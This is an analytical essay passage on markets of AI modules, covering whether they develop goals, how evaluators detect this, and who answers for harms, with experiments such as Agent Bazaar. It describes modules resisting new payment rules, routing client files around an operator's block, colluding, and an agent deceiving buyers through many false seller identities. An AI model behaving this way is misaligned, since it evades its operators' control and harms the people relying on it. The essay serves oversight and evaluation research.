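A bounded task can still be very large. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That job has a definite end, and a system can do it without having any preference about what happens afterwards.

Drexler also denied that a system of rational parts must itself be a rational agent. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of separate agents, and game theory shows that rational players can end up with results that all of them dislike. He expected services to help control one another, because services with different training and information could check each other's work, which would make it harder for them to collude. He accepted that people could build broad agents with long-term goals, but argued that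 they could get the same benefits without doing so.

Unlike Drexler's service, whose budget ends with its task, a module in the Hayek machine or in Economy of Minds keeps its balance from one job to the next, and a large balance leads to more copies of it. Selection therefore operates across all the jobs, even though each job is bounded. An operator who wanted something closer to Drexler's design could take back unspent credits after each job and choose the modules herself, but she would lose much of what the market does.

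### Whether competition or integration brings agents back

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented on Drexler's report in 2019 that it was plausible AI services would replace people in most skilled jobs well before any single system could do all those jobs. But he and other critics expected that competition, or the advantages of integration, would eventually lead to agents anyway.

The argument from competition is that customers will want to hand over whole projects. Suppose a company can either order 200 bounded tasks and spend an hour approving each result, or tell one system to run the whole project. The approvals take 200 hours, or five working weeks, so a rival that skips them finishes sooner. A system that runs the whole project has to set its own intermediate tasks. If it is told to keep the company profitable, its work also has no natural end.

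The argument from integration is that handing work from one module to another loses information. The solver in the lease system never receives the side letter that the reader left out, while a module that did both jobs might take it into account. Trade between modules can also waste credits. Suppose one module holds the only index of old leases and charges 1 credit for a lookup that costs it 0.1. A solver for which the lookup is worth 0.6 won't buy it, and the system loses the 0.5 credits it could have gained. A programmer could fix this by merging the two modules. But the merged module may then be the only supplier to the next module, and the same argument supports another merger.

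How far this merging goes depends on whether one module can do every job well, which the finance test in Economy of Minds left open. Drexler could also reply that merging two services produces a larger service, but not necessarily a long-term goal. The merged lease module still finishes when it has sent its answer.

Genewein and colleagues describe how agency could return without any merger. Many AI agents, each about as generally capable as a person, might form "group agents" such as fully automated corporations. Following the philosophers List and Pettit, they write that such a group may have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. They reason that AI may become more efficient when it specialises, that specialists must coordinate and cooperate, and that group agency "may easily emerge" from this cooperation. They cite Drexler for the idea that such systems could grow out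 of a market in AI services, although he had argued that the market itself needs no goal.

The step from cooperation to agency is the weakest. A miller and a baker depend on each other and cooperate through the price of flour, but they don't form a group with motives of its own. Genewein and colleagues cite theories of group agency but give no experiment in which specialisation produced it. Their premise about specialisation is also conditional. They say elsewhere in their report that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, with one general model working under different prompts, and that the efficiency gains often come from agents working in parallel.

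Their case is stronger for groups with central direction. Human organisations need deep hierarchies because people can communicate only so much information, but an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. If the employees were copies of one agent, they could also coordinate closely. Such a group might easily act as one agent, but it would look much more like a company than an economy, and an evaluator could start with the goal in the chief executive's instructions. The report leaves open which forms of organisation will arise in which situations.

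### Why a market can push back without a goal

Looking for an unassigned goal is difficult because ordinary markets already seem to resist control. Suppose a city caps the rent of a flat at $1,000 a month when the rent that would match tenants to flats is $1,300. More people want flats than can have them, so queues form, landlords neglect repairs, and some applicants offer secret payments. A tenant who would have paid $1,300 and values her time at $20 an hour would accept doing up to 15 hours a month of repairs that the landlord no longer does. At 15 hours, her rent plus the value of her time is back to $1,300.

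None of these people is trying to restore the old price. The tenant wants somewhere to live and the landlord wants income. Each would act the same way without knowing what rent would clear the market. The city blocked one way of deciding who gets a flat, but it didn't change the number of flats or the number of people who want them.

A system can have a goal even if each of its steps has a local explanation. A mouse would still want cheese even if a biologist could explain its behaviour cell by cell. But the local explanation helps predict what will stop the behaviour. If modules push back because each of them gains by it, they should stop when those gains end. An evaluator can use formal measures of goal-directedness to score how well the system reaches an end, but those measures alone can't show that nobody set that end. The evaluator also needs to find out who gains.

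### Spending on growth that no payer requested

A system might spend more and more of its income on additional modules, storage or data while the payer asks for the same number of answers. This would be a worrying sign, because more resources help with almost any goal.

It also has ordinary explanations. When a city caps the price of flour, shops may fill their storerooms because they expect to sell the flour for more once the cap ends. An observer could mistake the stockpile for a drive to expand. Modules may likewise invest because they expect later gains. Some growth also follows directly from the rules, since Economy of Minds creates mutated copies of its richest module whatever the modules do.

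The evaluator can separate investment from growth for its own sake by giving the work an end date. Suppose an index costs 30 credits to build and saves half a credit per answer, so it pays for itself after 60 answers. If the office says it will need only 40 more answers, building the index loses 10 credits. Modules that are investing should build it only when more than 60 answers remain.

If the modules still build the index, the evaluator should first check that they understood the announcement and had reason to believe it. A language model may also build indexes just because its training rewarded thorough preparation. She can test this by giving the model the same choice outside the market.

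### Resistance to a new payment rule

A market resists a rule change when its modules act against it. They might send the lawyers arguments for keeping the old rule, hold back work until the office restores it, or alter the record that the new rule depends on. Stross described car companies doing something similar when they paid lobbyists for laws that favoured driving. A market that adapts slowly isn't necessarily resisting, because modules with large balances take longer to go bankrupt.

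The participants' own interests usually explain such resistance, though it may still be harmful. Landlords campaign against a rent cap because it reduces their income, while tenants in capped flats campaign to keep it. Each group's interests predict which side it will take, so we don't need to suppose that the housing market itself has a goal.

An evaluator can use the ledger to estimate how much each module would lose under the new rule, then check whether the modules that resist are the ones that would lose. She can also compensate those modules and see whether they stop resisting. For example, the module that writes short answers might lose 1.5 credits a job when the office starts paying for full ones. If it stops objecting once the operator promises to make up the loss, it was protecting its income.

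Resistance is harder to explain by self-interest if it comes from modules that would gain from the change, or if a module spends 50 credits to avoid losing 30. Shared training could explain it, so she should repeat the test with modules built on different models. The modules might also be paying one another to resist. They would then be a coalition, and their combined balance would show whether resisting was worthwhile for them.

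### The same outcome by another route

This sign most closely matches the rent example. Suppose solvers compete for the reader's excerpts and pay 7.5 credits for them. The operator then caps bids at 5. The reader can no longer charge more than 5 for the excerpts, but it can make them useful only to a solver that also buys a one-line summary for 2.5, which brings the total price back to 7.5. If the operator bans the summaries, the reader may request computing time instead.

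Even if no module aims for 7.5, the excerpts are still worth that much to a solver, so a reader and a solver can both gain by getting around the cap. The evaluator should therefore keep the cap but remove the gain. She might add readers that can supply equally good excerpts for less, until competition alone brings the price down to 5. The extra payments should then stop. If solvers keep finding ways to pay 7.5 for something they can buy for 5, the excerpts' value no longer explains the pattern.

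The same method works for outcomes that matter more to the payer. Suppose modules have been sending client files to an outside service. The operator blocks the service, but the files start reaching it through another module. The modules may be doing this because they earn more when they use the service. To test this, the operator can set up an approved service that does the same work at a lower price and see whether the files still go to the old one.

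If they do, the evaluator can replace the modules, a few at a time, with modules built on different models and without the old prompts. If the pattern disappears, it probably came from the original modules. If it returns even though each new module loses credits by it, that would fit Critch's description of a process that continues regardless of who runs it. She would still have to check for a mistake in the market's rules, such as a hidden source of credits that rewards the old route. If there is none, and the modules keep finding new routes that lose them credits, she has good evidence of a goal that came from neither the payment rule nor any particular module.

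## Finding who answers for an outcome when no single module is at fault

A market of modules can do harm even if it has no goal of its own and none of its modules is faulty. Someone still has to correct the system and pay for the damage, but it can be hard to work out who. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it.

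*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) discusses the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company's safety standards were very bad, yet no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. Philosophers call such a shortfall a *responsibility gap*. But if an unforeseeable crush injures people in a town centre, and neither the pedestrians nor the police nor the council did anything wrong, there is no gap because there is no responsibility to assign. An evaluator has to find out whether a harmful market is more like the ferry company or the crush.

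### What a price leaves out

As the missing side letter showed, every module can pass its own test while the system gives a wrong answer. Prices can encourage such omissions. Suppose the reader can include exceptions to the notice clauses or leave them out. Lawyers accept 85% of answers that leave out the exceptions but 75% of answers that mention them, because they stop to check the exceptions. A finished answer is therefore worth 8.5 credits to the checker if it leaves them out and 7.5 if it mentions them. If competition passes the difference back along the chain, the reader earns 1 credit more for leaving the exceptions out.

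The reader's only information is the higher price, which could also result from the shorter excerpts being more accurate or quicker to process. Like Hayek's tin users, the reader can respond to a price without being told the reason for it, so perhaps no module has the information needed to detect the harm.

A module's own test can also miss faults inside the module. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. A test that covered only the model's code would have missed the dangerous advice.

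### When any two of three modules are enough

Suppose the law office removes a client's name from every document. Three modules then post questions on a public forum as part of their work. One mentions the client's building, another the rent, and the third the client's move-in date. Each detail fits many tenants, but any two together identify the client.

Lawyers often use a *but-for test*, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, no module caused the harm here, because if any one had stayed silent, the other two posts would still have identified the client. List makes the same point about voting. When a motion passes by a wide margin, every supporter can truthfully say that changing their vote would have made no difference.

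He suggests a subtler test, NESS, under which a contribution counts if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. The building and the rent identify the client together but not separately, so both posts count. The same reasoning applies to the third post.

NESS shows which modules contributed but not how much. The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, gives each module a share of the harm. That share is the fraction of possible posting orders in which the module's post completes the harm. Three modules can post in six orders. The second post always completes the harm, and each module posts second in two of the orders, so each bears a third.

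The shares change if the details differ in importance. Suppose the building is essential and either of the other details is enough to complete the identification.

| What identifies the client | But-for test | NESS | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two details | No module | All three | One third each |
| The building plus either other detail | The building module only | All three | Building 2/3, rent 1/6, date 1/6 |

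To calculate exact shares, the evaluator has to know what would have happened with every combination of modules. There are 8 combinations for three modules and 32,768 for fifteen, but she can estimate the shares from a random sample of orders.

A Shapley share measures contribution, not fault. If the modules couldn't see one another's posts, none of them knew that it was helping to identify anyone. Charging each module its Shapley share may not deter the harm. Suppose the harm costs 90 credits and each post earns its module 31. If the other two modules post anyway, the third earns 31, pays its share of 30, and gains 1 credit by posting. A rule that lets only one module post about each client would prevent the harm, but only the operator can make that rule.

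The shares also depend on who owns the modules. Suppose one company runs both the building module and the rent module. If the evaluator counts three separate parties, the company bears 60 of the 90 credits. If she counts the company as one party, it bears all 90, because its two posts alone identified the client.

### When the system acts against most of its modules

Responsibility can also disappear when a system combines its modules' judgments. Suppose the lease system should send the landlord a notice only if the lease allows the client to leave this year and the client has approved the notice. Three modules each output a judgment.

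| Module | Does the lease allow it? | Has the client approved? | Send the notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solver | Yes | No | No |
| Checker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the modules vote on each condition and the system acts on the results, it sends the notice even though two of the three modules would not have sent it. Philosophers call this conflict the *discursive dilemma*. In the court case that List uses to illustrate it, a defendant is liable only if three conditions hold, and each of three judges rejects a different one. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the court finds the defendant liable although every judge thinks he isn't. Nobody would answer for that verdict if responsibility fell only on those who supported it.

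The same thing can happen in a market that never holds a formal vote on the action. The system might buy three opinions on each condition and pass on only the majority answer. The module that sends the notice then receives "yes" for both conditions, with no sign that most of the advisers would have opposed sending it.

Better modules would make the conflict rarer, but they can't rule it out. List cites proofs that a group can't be sure of staying consistent if it follows the majority on every one of a set of logically connected questions. The designer therefore has to choose a procedure, and each one makes different mistakes. Suppose each module is independently right about each condition 80% of the time. When both conditions hold, voting on the conditions sends the notice about 80% of the time, and voting directly on the action sends it about 70% of the time. When the lease allows the notice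 but the client hasn't approved it, voting on the conditions wrongly sends it 9.3% of the time, and voting on the action does so 6.9% of the time. If the client would lose her home because of a wrongful notice, voting on the action may be better. Whoever chose the procedure can answer for that choice, even if no module can answer for the notice.

### Holding the system itself responsible

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that some organised groups are agents and can bear responsibility themselves. A group that sometimes overrules its members to stay consistent holds positions that no majority of them shares. List adds that economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. If researchers can't do without such explanations, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think these groups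 are agents.

Agency isn't enough for responsibility, since a thermostat meets his minimal definition of an agent. To be fit to be held responsible, an entity must meet three further conditions:

- It can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them.
- It has the information needed to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it.
- It has control over what it chooses.

List argues that a group can bear responsibility of its own even though it acts only through its members. By analogy, if a separate agent did the work of someone's cerebellum, the whole person would still be the one who acted. Members answer for their own parts in carrying out, authorising or designing what the group does, but these parts may not add up to the group's full responsibility.

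*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) extends the argument to machines. List regards a company as a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is people, so if companies can be responsible, suitably built AI systems could be too. He doesn't conclude that a system is responsible merely because nobody else is, since a hurricane can do great damage for which nobody is responsible, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. They might also need assets or insurance to pay for harm.

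As described so far, the lease system would not qualify. It has some of the relevant information and some control, but nothing in it checks whether an answer would wrong the client. To make it qualify, the operator would have to add a procedure that can stop an answer, give reasons and respond to a complaint. She would also have to fund it separately, because competition tends to remove any module that blocks answers the payer would have accepted. List describes two ways to build moral judgement into such a system. Designers can write rules, which are easier to verify but very hard to state fully, or train the system on examples, which may match human judgement better but is harder to check in advance.

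A market without such a procedure is more like the crowd in the town centre than like a company. List and Pettit's argument therefore gives little reason to blame the market itself, though it may give reason to blame the company that runs it.

### Keeping responsibility with the payer and the operator

On a rival view, the people and firms who set the payment rule should answer for what it produces. Da Silva's reply to List, *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022), gives part of the argument for this view. He argues that requiring AI to be "moral" is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that transferring liability to representatives fills the gap only by relying on rules of group responsibility that already have their own justification, so AI doesn't need new principles here.

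This view has practical advantages in a market of modules. The payer decides what earns credits, and the operator decides which modules can trade. Both also have assets outside the system, whereas a module's whole balance may be too small to cover the harm it causes.

Owners can also cause harm through their instructions. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people first choose the preferences of the AI agents that will bargain for them. An agent that is less desperate for a deal often gets better terms, so every owner has a reason to choose a stubborn one. In the sale of the index of old leases, for example, the reader's owner and the solver's owner might each tell their module to insist on 1.5 of the 2 credits to be gained. If both modules obey, the sale fails because of the owners' instructions, even though neither module malfunctioned.

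The main objection is that owners can't foresee what a complex system will do. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that manufacturers and operators can't be responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can't in principle predict. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses them, and he suggests *strict liability* for cases where making the system itself responsible is unrealistic. Owners or operators would then pay for any harm even if nobody could show negligence, as happens in the food industry. This would settle who pays without settling whether anyone did wrong, and it would give owners and operators a reason to make systems safer and buy insurance.

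This is the more workable position for a system with one payer and one operator, because it places the duty on people who can change the rules. It is harder to apply where trade crosses many systems, because there may be no one who designed the payment rules as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when different people and organisations control the agents, no single party may have access to the state of the whole system. They use the term *permeability* for how much an agent economy and the economy outside it can affect each other. No single actor controls permeability, so making an agent economy more isolated requires many owners to act together.

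### An outcome nobody sought, and one agent posing as many

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, tested language-model agents in two simulated markets that fail in different ways.

In the Crash, five firms sell the same product to 50 consumers for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with 500 credits and pays 1 credit per unit plus 2 a day in overheads. About 30 consumers arrive each day, look at a few randomly chosen firms, and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of money leaves the market permanently. If the firms share 30 sales equally, each needs to charge about 1.33 credits per unit to break even, before a tax on its cash. A firm that undercuts its rivals gains customers, but if all the firms keep undercutting one another, they all lose money.

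With each consumer comparing three firms, the results depended heavily on the model running the firms.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The high prices came after the collapse, when the surviving firm no longer had rivals. Each row covers only three runs, or 15 firms, so the gap between Gemini and GPT is three bankruptcies.

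Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. When each consumer saw only one firm, three of these "stabilizing" firms out of five brought bankruptcies down to 20% or less for all the models. When consumers compared three firms, bankruptcies with Gemini and GPT stayed above 80% even with three stabilizing firms, and with Gemini they fell to 7% only when all five firms were stabilizing. When consumers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when every firm had the instruction.

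No firm sought the collapse, and a test of any one firm's pricing might show only a seller trying to win customers. But the experiment helps locate responsibility, because changing either the model alone or the number of prices consumers compared alone changed the result. The person who chose the model and the market rules could have prevented many of the failures. Claude's firms all survived in one version of the market and mostly failed in another, so a good result in one market isn't enough to approve a model for another.

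In the Lemon Market, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. Some of the sellers are false identities controlled by a single deceiver, who gives each one a different writing style and advertises poor cars as better ones. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000. Buyers rate sellers after each purchase. When fewer than 30% of an identity's recent ratings are positive, the deceiver retires it and opens a new one, which starts with a positive rating of 80%. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a *Sybil attack*.

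The deceiver took less than 5% of revenue when three of the twelve sellers were false, and 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model, when nine were. Buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, since three quarters of the sellers were false in the second case. But honest trade suffered too, because bids fell from about ten a round to six. Honest sellers' ratings stayed nearly perfect while false sellers' ratings fell to 40% or 50%, yet ordinary buyers didn't consistently use the difference. When half the sellers were false, telling buyers to check prices, ratings and descriptions against one another cut the deceiver's share by about 30%.

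Responsibility is easier to assign here than in the Crash, because one party intended the fraud and profited from it. But that party is hard to find, because the ledger lists one agent as nine sellers. An evaluator who examined each identity separately would see nine small frauds instead of one large one.

Karten and colleagues also trained a small model on both markets. In the Crash, firms without the stabilizing instruction went from never surviving to surviving 68% of the time when they traded alongside the trained model. In the Lemon Market, detection of false sellers rose only from 88% to 92%. The trained model ranked first of 20 on a combined score for stability, honesty, welfare and profit. That ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was trained on the same kind of score and against an opponent that never adapted.

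### Comparing a group with a single agent

Karten and colleagues compare models and instructions, but they don't compare a group of agents with one agent doing the same work. That comparison could show whether dividing the work causes harm that the model wouldn't cause alone. Hadfield and Koh noted in 2025 that there were still few tests of how AI agents perform in groups, and that small differences in individual behaviour can have much larger effects once agents respond to one another.

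An evaluator could run the comparison on the lease system with 200 leases whose correct dates she already knows. All the versions should use the same language model, tools and computing budget:

- One agent does the whole job.
- A reader, a solver and a checker work in a fixed order without payments.
- The same three kinds of module compete for work and pay one another.

She should measure the acceptance rate and also count the wrong dates that the lawyers accept. If both divided versions make more of these errors than the single agent, dividing the work is probably the cause. If only the market makes more, she should look at the payments.

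She also has to decide beforehand what counts as harm. If one agent ran all five firms in the Crash, it would have no reason to undercut itself, so the bankruptcies might disappear. But it could also charge customers a monopoly price from the first day. Whether the single agent looked less harmful than the five firms would depend on whether she measured bankruptcies or prices.

### Records, tests and named owners

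An evaluator can't work out which modules were responsible for an accident if the system kept only prices. For each bid, the ledger should record what the module saw, which version of its prompt it used, and what reason it gave. The first two matter more, because a language model's stated reason may not describe what produced its choice. They let the evaluator rerun the job with a module removed or with different information, which is also how she would calculate Shapley shares. List supports a similar proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which continuously records a robot's sensor readings and internal state for investigators.

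Testing has to cover whole chains as well as individual modules. The evaluator can give the system a test lease with a side letter, or a client file with two identifying details, and check the final output. She should judge that output against the known facts, because the payment rule may itself reward the fault.

The amount of testing required is a serious objection to this. A system with five jobs and six modules for each has only 30 modules but 7,776 possible chains. Random sampling works well for common faults. If 5% of chains produce the harm, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one chain in 1,000 does, the same chance requires about 3,000 tests. It makes sense to run most of the tests on chains that are used most often or could do the most damage.

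The payment rule also needs a named owner, such as a partner at the law office. The owner should record what the rule pays for, how that differs from what the office wants, and who checks the difference. The owner also needs access to the ledger and the power to stop payments. Without them, the owner would fail List's conditions of information and control, and the office would only have chosen someone to blame. The same person could approve any exchange of credits for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a separate currency for AI agents could partly insulate the wider economy from failures in their markets, but only if someone regulates the points of exchange.

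Finally, the operator should link every module to its owner. In the Lemon Market, the deceiver profits from abandoning a badly rated identity because a new one starts with a better rating. If a new identity inherited its owner's record, that advantage would disappear. The operator could also count an owner's modules as one party when she divides liability or looks for coalitions.

These records create a privacy problem. The lease ledger would contain extracts from clients' files, and a list of owners could reveal which companies are working on what. Modules that could read one another's reasons might also find it easier to collude. The operator can reduce these risks by keeping the full records with an independent auditor, deleting client material after a fixed period, and telling traders only whether two modules share an owner, not who the owner is. But a missed deadline in a ten-year lease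 may go unnoticed for years, so deleting the material too soon could destroy the evidence before anyone looks for it.
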